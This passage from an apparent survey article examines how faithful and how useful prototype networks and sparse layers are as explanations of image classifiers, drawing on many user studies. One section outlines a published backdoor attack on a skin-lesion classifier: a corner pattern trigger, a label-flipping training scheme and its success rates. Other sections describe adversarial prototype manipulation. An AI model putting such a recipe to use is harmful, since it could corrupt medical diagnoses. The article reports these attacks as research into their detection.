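| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26% | 35.03% | 89.92% |
| ACE | 53.25% | 30.56% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.79% | 36.74% | 85.40% |

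No method did well on matches. Even with TesNet, people saw a similarity in fewer than half of the pairs that were most important to the network's prediction. This result supports HIVE's finding. The misleading rectangles and the four-point scale weren't used here, so neither can be the main cause of the mismatch.

ProtoPNet's score was 96.01 per cent in the third test but 54.5 per cent in HIVE. In both tasks the correct answer was the class the model had chosen, because HIVE used only photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly. The displays differed, though, because Davoodi and colleagues printed a class number and a relative confidence beside each prototype. If seven of the ten prototypes carry the number 12, a participant can answer 12 without looking at the bird. The test therefore shows that people can follow the last step of the calculation, but not that they can follow the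 comparison of images.

ProtoPool did badly even on that last step. Each of its prototypes belongs to several classes, so the display listed the three main ones, and people couldn't get the answer by simple counting. The user study that Song and colleagues cite is consistent with this.

The third test also left out the most difficult cases, because Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which the model would reach the same decision from its ten best matches alone. ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet did so for most bird photographs, but ProtoPool kept only 12 per cent of its decisions. With 100 of its 202 prototypes, it still kept only 39 per cent, so its small pool of shared prototypes did not produce short explanations.

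*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* applies a stricter criterion, counting how many similarity scores are needed to justify a classification. The average is more than ten on every data set except handwritten digits. Both results can be true, because a decision may stay the same when the other scores are removed, even if higher values for those scores could have changed it.

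Reducing the number of prototypes does not solve the problem either. With one prototype for each of seven classes of cats and dogs, TesNet reached about 88 per cent accuracy, but its prototypes had very little similarity to the regions they matched. "This looks like that" suggests a close resemblance to a person, but the network can classify an image correctly as long as it is closer to the right prototype than to the others. For example, if the squared distances are 9 to the fox prototype and 10 to the wolf prototype, the network can correctly predict a fox although neither prototype looks much like the animal.

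### Why ProtoTree does well in one study and badly in the other

In Davoodi and colleagues' first test, people judged almost nine in ten of ProtoTree's prototypes interpretable, but in HIVE, people using the same kind of network did barely better than guessing. Participants in the first test had to judge whether a marked patch would be a good reason for calling something a bird, a car or a lion, and a clear picture of a wing is enough for that. HIVE's participants instead had to decide whether the wing in the prototype was also present in a new photograph of a similar species, which depends on how well the prototype matches the photograph. When Davoodi and colleagues tested ProtoTree's matches, people found them convincing only 34.97 per cent of the time.

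Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of the decision test because a tree does not add up scores. They refer instead to HIVE, which they say found the tree structure interpretable. That reading seems generous, since the 86.5 per cent came from the fruit tree.

Sharing prototypes between classes also makes them harder for people to interpret. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people the prototypes for a class of everyday objects and asked them to choose the class from ten options. Participants chose correctly 98 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 55 per cent with ProtoTree. ProtoPNet's prototypes all come from the class being identified, whereas many classes share the early prototypes on a path through ProtoTree's tree. On the path to "snowmobile", nearly all the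 prototypes suggested an aeroplane until the last one, which contained snow.

Participants can score well on this guessing task even if some prototypes are not useful. They unanimously found only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's useful for identifying the class. A few good pictures are enough to recognise a snowmobile, and the rest may show background or repeat each other.

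### Nearest neighbours compared with heatmaps

Showing whole training photographs avoids the problem of unclear patches. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this approach in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* with 320 members of the public. Each participant saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw a post-hoc explanation made up of the three training photographs of the predicted class nearest in latent space. One third of the photographs had correct labels, one third had wrong labels, and the rest were adversarial, meaning slightly altered to make the classifier fail.

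| What participants saw besides the label | Correct judgements, everyday objects | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and heatmap of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the classifier's confidence. A separate program produced the heatmap of the main object without any information about the classifier, yet this heatmap was about as useful as GradCAM.

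Neighbours gave the best results with everyday objects. If a classifier calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, the neighbours show parrots with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, so most people can see the mistake. But with dog breeds, people who saw neighbours did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score. A layperson who cannot tell two breeds apart sees three very similar dogs and concludes that the label is right.

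Whether a display looks helpful or harmful also depends on how many of the labels in the test are wrong. When the researchers set aside the adversarial photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs, people shown neighbours judged 82.9 per cent of the dog labels correctly. They did better than people shown any other display, and better than a rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.5, which was right for 81.1 per cent. Most labels are right in ordinary use, so an explanation that encourages people to accept labels can raise their overall accuracy. On adversarial photographs of dogs, where every label was wrong, people did best with the confidence score alone.

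Eleven researchers in machine learning did a similar task with everyday objects. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps. The groups are very small, but the difference is in the same direction as in the results from the public.

### Marking the parts that match

Showing someone a similar photograph does not tell them which details make it similar to the new one. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes classifiers that compare details and show the matches to the user. Each classifier first finds the 50 training photographs most similar overall to the new one. It then divides each photograph into 49 patches and re-ranks the 50 by their five best pairs of matching patches. The most common class among the top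 20 becomes the prediction. The user sees up to five of these 20 photographs with boxes around the matching patches, so the explanation shows comparisons that the classifier used.

About 60 people tested each type of explanation. Half of the predictions they judged were wrong. This table gives the results for birds, using the more successful of two ways of matching patches:

| What participants saw | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | All judgements correct |
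|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.87% | 41.22% | 65.50% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.28% | 33.22% | 64.75% |
| Neighbours with matching patches | 85.99% | 53.45% | 69.72% |

The 96.28 per cent follows from the other two figures in its row. Plain neighbours left overall accuracy almost unchanged but made people more willing to accept both right and wrong predictions. The marked patches made people more sceptical. People who saw them rejected a few more correct predictions than people without an explanation did, but caught many more mistakes.

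Each group judged a different classifier's predictions on different photographs, which could explain some of the differences. A fairer comparison used the same neighbours with and without the boxes. For birds, accuracy was 69.72 per cent with boxes and 65.72 per cent without, a statistically significant difference. The boxes may help because they sometimes land on sky or branches, which shows that the evidence is poor. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also suggest that re-ranking by patches produces more varied neighbours, which give people more chances to notice a difference.

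With everyday objects, the boxes made no significant difference. People without an explanation did best, at 81.56 per cent, while those with plain neighbours reached 75.76 per cent. Most people can recognise a toaster without help, so examples may only make them doubt their own judgement. In the 2021 study, by contrast, neighbours helped with everyday objects. There, every group judged the same classifier, and the neighbours came from the predicted class after the classifier had decided. Here the groups had different classifiers, so the neighbours may not be the reason for the lower score.

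### Choosing examples that can reveal a mistake

Most displays show only neighbours from the predicted class. If a classifier mistakes an elegant tern for a Caspian tern, the display shows the Caspian terns that look most like the bird in the photograph, which makes the wrong answer as convincing as possible. In *PCNN* (2023), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier bird experiment in which people accepted 81.5 per cent of wrong predictions after seeing such examples.

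One remedy is to show a similar example from each of the classes the classifier rates most probable, so that users can see whether another class fits better. A study with 60 people compared two displays of five bird photographs. People judged 54.55 per cent of predictions correctly when all five photographs showed the predicted species, and 64.58 per cent when each showed a different species. They improved because they accepted fewer wrong predictions.

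The method works only if the right species is among those shown. The classifier's ten most probable species included the right one for 98.63 per cent of the test photographs. A second network that compared the photograph with one neighbour from each probable species raised the classifier's accuracy from 85.83 to 88.59 per cent, so the competing examples contained information that the classifier had not used.

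Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, kept to the predicted class but chose typical members of it instead of the closest ones. Their 98 participants judged a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the researchers expected them not to know. The method first finds the regions that matter most for recognising each digit. It then calculates a typical image *P* of the predicted digit, in which each pixel has its median value across the training images, and selects the three training images *N* with the lowest values of

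$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert M^i \odot (N - P) \rVert^2$$

Each mask *M*ⁱ is 1 inside one important region and 0 elsewhere, so the formula adds up the differences between *N* and *P* in those regions only. The formula does not include the image being classified, which affects the choice of examples only through its predicted class. The examples are therefore prototypes of the class rather than neighbours of the image, and two different images that the network classifies as a 4 would get the same ones.

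Half of the 36 readings were wrong. On a five-point scale for correctness, people shown typical examples rated the wrong readings 2.49, while people shown ordinary neighbours rated them 2.83. The two groups rated the right readings almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. People shown typical examples also judged more readings correctly (70 against 65 per cent) and took about 13 seconds per item instead of 16. An image that is not a 4 stands out beside a typical 4, but the nearest 4 may be badly written and hide the difference.

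This improvement is modest, and the explanations are less faithful. The typical examples show what the network's answer ought to look like, but not what in the image led to it. That may not matter to someone who only needs to decide whether to accept a reading, but someone trying to repair the network needs to know which images it confused.

The participants did not notice the benefit. Ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Both groups found the examples much more helpful for correct readings than for wrong ones, although people need the most help when a reading is wrong.

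### Foreseeing failures

A user may also want to know in advance when a model will fail. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, gave people labelled images from two classes and asked whether a classifier would label each one correctly. Information about an image's nearest neighbours in latent space improved their predictions, but it may also have changed how they classified the images. If so, seeing neighbours makes people a less independent check on the model, as happened with the simple apartment formula.

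*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) studied a program that drives a car in a video game. The program learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training favours those that earn more reward. Vamshi and Yang added a prototype network that chooses each action by comparing the current situation with a stored one, such as a typical braking situation. People chose the stored situations in earlier versions of this design, but here an algorithm selected them from recorded drives.

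Two groups of 25 people judged how safely the car would drive in 20 situations. One group saw the prototypes, and the other read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Ten situations came from the normal game, where the car drove safely. The other ten had new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in all of them. The groups rated the normal situations similarly. In the altered ones, people without prototypes tended to overestimate the car's safety, while people with prototypes rated it more accurately. Vamshi and Yang conclude that prototypes helped people anticipate failures, even though they did not increase the confidence people reported overall.

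This result is encouraging because the prototypes did not simply make people trust the program more. But every failure happened in a situation that looked unfamiliar, so participants may have learned from the prototypes what normal roads looked like and then marked anything unusual as unsafe. That skill is useful, but it would not help with failures on ordinary roads, and the study did not include any.

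### Which experiments measure error detection

In many studies of prototypes, people only rate what they see. *ProDG* (2026) generates pictures of prototypes, and participants in its study rated their similarity and coherence from 1 to 5. They also chose which of two explanations better matched an image, one from the classes the model favoured and one from random classes. Neither task tests whether people can tell that a prediction is wrong. In the *DisParQ* (2026) study, 120 participants rated how consistently each prototype showed one part. They also picked which of four regions in a new image the model had matched with the prototype, a task that measures simulatability for a single comparison.

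| What participants do | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rate or choose clear prototypes and similar matches | Judged quality of the explanation | *ProDG*; the first two tests by Davoodi and colleagues |
| Say how much they trust a model or what accuracy they would give up for explanations | Preference | Trust ratings in Ford and Keane; the accuracy question in Kim and colleagues |
| Guess which class or region the model chose | Simulatability | *DisParQ*; the third test by Davoodi and colleagues |
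| Decide whether a prediction is right when some are wrong | Error detection | The agreement task in Kim and colleagues; Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen; Ford and Keane |

Quality ratings still help find faults. If people see no similarity in a match, they can hardly use it to check the prediction. But the agreement task showed that a prediction can be wrong even when the prototype is clear and the match is convincing.

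Overall accuracy can mislead even when a task includes wrong predictions. A person who accepts every prediction scores 50 per cent when half are wrong and 80 per cent when a fifth are wrong. Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions reveals this habit, and comparison with a group that saw no explanations shows whether the examples caused it. The experiments by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen and by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen included such a group, but HIVE and the Kannada study did not.

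Nearly all the participants were also laypeople, judging birds, dogs or digits they could not name. An ornithologist might notice that a wing bar matched to one in a past example is the wrong colour, or might ignore the examples. Kim and colleagues recommend testing explanations with experts who would use the model in their work, as some medical studies have done with clinicians.

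## Does a network judge resemblance the way people do?

A part-prototype network often measures resemblance differently from people, because training puts the patch vectors wherever they help separate the classes. Training doesn't ensure that patches close together in latent space look alike to a person, which may be why Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's ratings and ProtoTree's similarity scores. Chen and Rudin, who helped design ProtoPNet, concede in *This Looks Like Those* that someone who sees a single pair of patches often can't tell whether the network compared their colour or their shape.

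### Noise and compression marks

"This looks like that" explains a decision only if the viewer and the network find things similar for the same reasons. This requires that patches that look similar to the network also look similar to a person, and vice versa. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found failures of both kinds in ProtoPNets trained on bird photographs.

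To test the first condition, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it well, such as a bird's head. They searched for small changes to the pixels that would move the best match elsewhere in the photograph. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. The network still named the right species, but in one example it matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than the real head had before. In a test on 200 photographs, the researchers could move the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5 per cent of cases with one image network and 93.0 per cent with another.

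Training on deliberately altered images reduced these success rates to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent. It also cut accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 percentage points, to 56.3 and 58.8 per cent.

Noise like this has to be made deliberately, but the problem in the other experiment could occur without an adversary. Hoffmann and colleagues chose half of the 200 species at random and saved their photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, as could happen when a data set combines several sources. The compression leaves faint marks that people barely see. Three ProtoPNets trained on this mixture reached 80 to 82 per cent accuracy on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45 to 50 per cent on the uncompressed originals.

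The networks had evidently learned to use the marks as a sign of the species. Their explanations did not reveal this, since they showed one part of a bird beside a similar part of another. When the researchers removed the marks from a photograph, the similarity scores fell sharply and different prototypes scored highest. Compressing random training images of every species made the scores steadier and brought accuracy on the originals to between 76 and 78 per cent, but did not fully remove the problem.

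### Birds explained by cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) asked whether the prototypes need to resemble the birds at all. They used ProtoViT, which processes images with a vision transformer, a network in which every patch exchanges information with the others. A ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four small patches, and its similarity to an image is the sum of the patches' cosine similarities, at most 4.

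The researchers trained the network on birds in the usual way. They then replaced each prototype with the closest vector from a photograph of a car, and adjusted the final weights to suit. In another version, the replacements came from 13 bird species that were not in the data set. This table gives the accuracy on bird photographs:

| Image network | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
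|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

One of these networks recognised a least auklet mainly because the bird's eye matched a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23. It also matched the blue parts of a lazuli bunting with blue parts of cars.

A network can tell species apart using prototypes that look nothing like them, because the prototypes serve as reference points. Distances to three church towers determine a walker's position in a similar way. Two species can differ reliably in how far they lie from prototypes of a headlight and a door, and the final layer needs only that difference. The explanation is still faithful in the narrow sense that it shows the similarities the network uses to compute its prediction.

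The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes mean anything. It does not prove that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless, since the researchers chose the replacements on purpose. The version with other bird species is more worrying in practice, because users would notice that a headlight is odd, but few would notice a bird of the wrong species.

Baniecki and Biecek also attacked PIP-Net, a part-prototype network that has no projection step and is therefore safe from this kind of replacement. They planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the prediction whenever a small pattern appears in a corner of the image. During training, they gave images with the pattern the opposite label and used a penalty to keep the network's internal description of each such image close to that of the clean version. At its most effective, the attack reversed 91.0 per cent of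 skin lesion diagnoses, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 87.6 to 87.5 per cent. The explanations usually did not highlight the pattern. Another version of the attack, which also let the explanation change to favour the false diagnosis, reversed 97.3 per cent.

Checking the prototypes beforehand would not expose the backdoor, because no clean image contains the pattern. An attacker needs control over training, which few outsiders have. But medical images often contain accidental marks that coincide with a diagnosis, and a network could learn to depend on them without any attacker.

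### Where the match is

The network can also respond to parts of the image outside the box it shows. A vector's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) calculated that in most of the image networks used for prototypes, the average receptive field at the layer that makes the comparison is the whole photograph, and that the smallest average covers about 70 per cent of it. Yet ProtoPNet's box, which comes from an enlarged similarity map, marks only a small region.

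In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much a match depends on the picture outside the box. They kept the pixels inside the box unchanged and searched for changes outside it that would weaken the best match. The similarity would stay the same if the box contained everything the match depended on, but in an ordinary ProtoPNet it fell by 23.7 per cent on average.

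They tried two remedies. The first covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, so that the network learns to work with small visible areas. The second runs each image through the network again with everything outside the box blacked out, and adds a penalty for any change in the similarity map.

| ProtoPNet training | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before the changes | Accuracy after the changes |
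|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Random covering | 5.0% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Random covering and penalty | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

Random covering seems worthwhile, since it removed most of the problem and slightly raised accuracy. TesNet, the network with perpendicular prototypes, lost only 3.4 per cent of its similarity even with ordinary training. Sacha and colleagues attribute this to how it measures similarity. These figures come from a deliberate search for the most damaging changes, so an ordinary change of background would probably do less damage.

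Carmichael and colleagues changed the architecture instead. Their PixPNet cuts off the image network at an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller, and draws the box around the exact receptive field of the matching vector. To compare heat maps, they started from an image of random noise and restored the real pixels one at a time, beginning with those the map marked as most important. A map scores better if the similarity to the prototype recovers after fewer pixels are restored.

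| Image network, with the layer where it stops | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed with PixPNet's map | Pixels needed with an enlarged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

The corrected maps are clearly better. But a box that covers 70 per cent of a photograph doesn't pick out a part of a bird, and the most accurate PixPNet, with 81.8 per cent accuracy, has a receptive field of 100 per cent of the image. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only such network that truly locates parts. That description is fair only for the versions with small receptive fields, which are about six points less accurate.

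An accurate box can still mark an unhelpful part of the image. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, scored networks on coverage, which combines the share of prototypes that land on a labelled part of the bird with the share of parts that some prototype captures. PixPNet scored 0.250 and ProtoPNet 0.443, where 1 is perfect. The measure may underrate PixPNet, because a prototype must overlap at least a fifth of a part to count, and a small box can easily cover less than that of a large wing. ProtoPNet's prototypes can be badly placed too. In one example, five of its ten goldfinch prototypes were on the background.

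### Naming the property behind a match

Even a correct location doesn't show which visual properties the network compared there. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* describes a test for five properties: hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture. The method weakens one property at a time, such as by shifting the colours or warping the outline, and recalculates the similarity at the same place in the image. The drop in similarity is the property's importance. If a match scores 5.0 at first, 4.8 with different colours and 2.0 with the texture smoothed away, then hue has an importance of 0.2 and texture 3.0.

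In one example, a patch of a spotted catbird matched a patch of a differently coloured bird. The method showed that hue hardly mattered and that the network had responded to texture, contrast and shape, presumably the dotted pattern. Without this information, a person might think the prototype stood for green plumage.

This remedy addresses the gap between the network's and people's judgments of similarity most directly, but it can find only the properties that somebody thought to vary. Compression marks are not among them. Because the method changes texture by removing fine noise, it might well label these marks "texture", which would lead the user to picture feathers. The method is also a post-hoc explanation, and needing one is awkward for a network that is supposed to be interpretable by design.

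### Consistency and stability

In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) proposed two scores that require no human judges, only photographs of birds whose parts people have already marked. For each prototype, they draw a box of fixed size around the best match in each photograph and record which parts fall inside. A prototype is consistent if its box contains the same part in a large enough share of the test photographs of its species. For example, with a threshold of 80 per cent, a prototype whose box contains the head in 85 out of 100 photographs is consistent. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent. The stability score is the average percentage of photographs in which the box contains the same parts after the researchers add noise.

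Carmichael and colleagues list these scores for networks trained on the bird photographs:

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.5 | 24.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 24.9 | 58.9 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| TesNet | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| The network designed by Huang and colleagues | 73.2 | 73.5 |

Three quarters of ProtoPNet's prototypes therefore do not stand for any one part, which is a serious fault in a network meant to compare parts. The scores detect this fault well but are of little use for judging resemblance. A prototype that always lands on the head would be perfectly consistent even if it were responding to compression marks there. TesNet is far more consistent than ProtoPNet, but participants in Davoodi and colleagues' study found its matches hardly more convincing.

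A network that was not designed to be interpretable can also score high. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) describes a method for finding prototypes in an ordinarily trained network. The method scored 4 to 9 points higher on consistency than earlier part-prototype designs across four image networks.

### Proving which similarities are enough

Even sensible matches can mislead when the display leaves out the weaker ones. The penguin example in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* uses an invented network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes:

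| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first image | Similarity, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For the first image, the emperor's score is 47 and the royal's is 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. For the second, the emperor's score is 137 and the royal's is still 115, so it predicts an emperor. In both cases, the best match is a royal beak with a similarity of 8. A display that shows only the best match would give the same explanation for two different predictions.

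An abductive latent explanation is a set of similarities such that any image with those similarities must get the same prediction. The method finds such sets by calculating limits on the similarities it leaves out. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, then the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second prototype. The explanation is complete when no values within these limits could change the predicted class.

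This solves the problem of omitted evidence but produces the long explanations described earlier. It doesn't address whether the network judges resemblance as people do, because the proof starts from the similarities the network computes. If a bird classifier had car prototypes, the method could still prove that similarity to a headlight and two door handles guarantees a prediction of least auklet.

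### Parts learned without labels

Another approach starts from a network whose features already follow the parts of objects. *DisParQ* builds on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, and leaves that network unchanged. It learns a list of 1,024 concepts, allows at most 16 in any one image, and assigns each location to exactly one of them. A separate code records how the concept looks in each instance, such as which kind of wheel is present. Because the concepts are not trained to separate the classes, they are less likely to capture whatever happens to distinguish one species from another.

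On ImageNet, a simple classifier was only slightly less accurate using DisParQ's output (83.2 per cent) than using DINOv2's (83.4 per cent). DisParQ's concepts also corresponded to the same part across images more consistently than those of methods that rely on language. The study with 120 people supported this finding, though it did not test error detection.

That is encouraging for the meaning of single concepts. The prediction is less transparent than ProtoPNet's, because a small transformer combines the concepts and their codes before they reach the classifier, so a user cannot add up each concept's points to get the class score. DINOv2 also mixes information from the whole image into every patch, so the location problem remains.

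### Why post-hoc methods are still more common

*This looks like what?* reviews 53 papers on part-prototype models from 2019 to 2025 and concludes that they have not become a competitive alternative to post-hoc explanation. The main problem it identifies is that the prototypes are often redundant, ambiguous or irrelevant to the task. Showing several patches for each prototype helps, but users must still work out what the patches have in common. In a model of house prices, for example, each prototype was a large piece of a street scene, and nobody could tell which things in it had raised or lowered the price.

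The survey also finds little theory, no standard way of evaluating the models, and few applications beyond telling similar species or car models apart. Of the 53 papers, 42 deal with images. Forty-five present methods and only three are analyses, so researchers have put much more effort into new designs than into checking whether existing ones work. Another practical advantage of post-hoc methods is that people can apply them to a network they already have.

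### Can users rely on a visible mismatch?

Defenders of prototype networks can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that if the network matches a bird's head with a stomach, the user can see the mistake and distrust the prediction. In an ordinary network, the user would not see the same mistake. This reply follows from Rudin and colleagues' point that an interpretable model may rightly produce distrust.

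The reply depends on bad matches accompanying wrong predictions. In the stomach experiment, the matches were absurd but every prediction was right. Users of the car-prototype network who rejected every prediction with an odd match would reject mostly correct answers. Even in ordinary networks, people see no similarity in more than half of the matches, and odd matches this common soon lose their value as a warning. The compression experiment showed the opposite problem, since the matches looked fine and users couldn't see the real reason for the prediction.

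Users must also look for mismatches and be able to recognise them. Baniecki and Biecek think confirmation bias makes this harder, and Kim and colleagues blamed the same bias for people's acceptance of wrong predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues add that people easily spot a flaw in pictures of birds but are much less likely to spot one in medical images, where they may be relying on the network to show them which patterns matter.

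The reply is more convincing for developers than for users. A developer has time to go through all the prototypes, delete those that show sky or branches, and check whether the scores hold steady under compression and a change of background, while a user who sees one prediction at a time can't do any of this.

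## What should be kept few when the input is an image?

For an image, it makes sense to limit the number of learned features that decide the prediction, but not the number of pixels. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier understandable because it used only a few pixels. Unlike a column in a table, a pixel is only a position in a grid. The pixel at row 40, column 60 may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next, and moving the camera slightly changes which part of the same bird it shows.

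A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a method such as LassoNet could cut them to a hundred. The network would then have to recognise a sparrow from the same hundred positions in every photograph, wherever the bird was. Even if that worked, a reader who knew the positions would not know what the network detected there. Positions carry some meaning when the images are all aligned, as in centred handwritten digits, where the middle pixel usually has ink in a 1 and none in a 0. A saliency map avoids fixed positions by highlighting different pixels in each photograph, but it shows only where the evidence is, not what the network identified it as.

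A learned feature, such as one that responds to a bird's striped wings, can keep its meaning wherever the bird appears in the image. Many image networks average each feature over all positions and then calculate each class's score as a weighted sum of these averages. This last layer is a linear model whose inputs are learned features, so the penalties that statisticians developed for tabular data also work on it.

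### A sparse last layer on a frozen network

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replace only the last layer of a trained network. Their main example is ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 2,048 features before the last layer. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the original last layer has more than two million weights.

They first record the value of every feature for every training image and rescale each feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that the penalty treats all features alike. They then fit the new layer with the elastic net. For a single numerical output, this means solving

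$$\min_{\beta,\,\beta_0} \; \frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta + \beta_0 - y \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right)$$

where each row of *X* holds the features of one of *N* images, *y* holds the correct outputs and *β* holds the weights. The constant α divides the penalty between its squared part and its L1 part. For classification, a classification loss takes the place of the squared error.

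The fitting starts with λ so large that every weight is zero, then lowers it step by step to produce a series of layers from empty to dense, called a regularisation path. Wong and colleagues choose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out images is within 5 per cent of the best. Existing software could not handle a problem of this size, so they wrote a program that computes the whole path in hours on one graphics processor.

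On ImageNet, the chosen layer used about 20 features per class instead of 2,048, and accuracy fell only from 74.03 to 72.24 per cent. Wong and colleagues also checked whether this was any better than reading the ten largest weights of the original layer:

| Features used for each class | Accuracy, original layer | Accuracy, sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.03% | 72.24% |
| Only the ten with the largest weights | 58.46% | 69.78% |
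| All except those ten | 55.22% | 10.84% |

The ten largest weights are not very useful for understanding the original layer, because the other features perform almost as well without the top ten. In the sparse layer, the top ten features account for nearly all of the performance. The table is good evidence that making a model sparse is different from shortening its explanation.

To test whether people benefit, Wong and colleagues ran a Mechanical Turk study with 1,000 tasks for each layer. Annotators saw five features, chosen at random from those the layer used for some class, along with their weights but not the name of the class. Each feature appeared as pictures, including an artificial image that activates it strongly. Annotators then picked which of three photographs best fitted the features. An answer counted as correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for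 the class. Annotators were correct 63 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 per cent with the original one, where guessing would give 33 per cent. The result held whether or not the chosen photograph belonged to the class, so annotators were following the model and not just recognising the object.

This is a clear gain in simulatability. Part of it must come from five features being about a quarter of those the sparse layer uses for a class and a tiny fraction of those the original uses. The study did not ask annotators to detect wrong predictions.

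The pictures also depended on how the network was trained, which is separate from sparsity. Wong and colleagues note that pictures from an ordinary network are often hard to interpret, so the ones in their main text come from a network trained to resist adversarial changes to the image. Its features look more natural. For the class "quill", they show a feathery texture and a glass bottle, so a reader can guess that the network recognises a quill partly by the ink bottle behind it. But this network's accuracy on ImageNet was only 61.23 per cent before it was made sparse, nearly thirteen points below the ordinary network's. Cutting the features lowered accuracy by less than two points.

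### Five features per class

Twenty features with different weights are still hard to compare across classes, so a group in Hannover has built a series of image networks with about five features per class. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) was the first of these to simplify the weights as well. It allows the relation between a feature and a class to be only positive, negative or neutral. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gives every class exactly five features and scores the class by their unweighted sum.

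QPM starts from an ordinary network with 2,048 features, trained with an extra penalty that makes different features respond to different places in the image. A solver then decides which 50 features to keep and which five each class should use:

$$\max_{s,\,W} \; \sum_{c,d} a_{cd}\, w_{cd}\, s_d \;-\; \sum_{d,d'} r_{dd'}\, s_d\, s_{d'} \;+\; \sum_d b_d\, s_d$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_d s_d = 50, \qquad \sum_d w_{cd}\, s_d = 5 \;\text{ for every class } c$$

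Here *s*ᵈ is 1 if the network keeps feature *d*, and *w* with subscripts *c* and *d* is 1 if class *c* uses it. The first term rewards features that correlate with the classes they serve, the second penalises keeping two features that duplicate each other, and the third rewards features that respond to a small area. No two classes may have the same five features, which is easy to satisfy because 50 features can form more than two million sets of five. After the solver finishes, training resumes with the assignment fixed, so that the features adapt to the classes that share them.

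The following results are for ResNet-50. The total number of features is the one for the bird photographs.

| Model | Features in total | Features per class | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 76.1% |
| Sparse layer from Wong and colleagues, cut to five | 809 | 5 | 78.0% | 58.0% |
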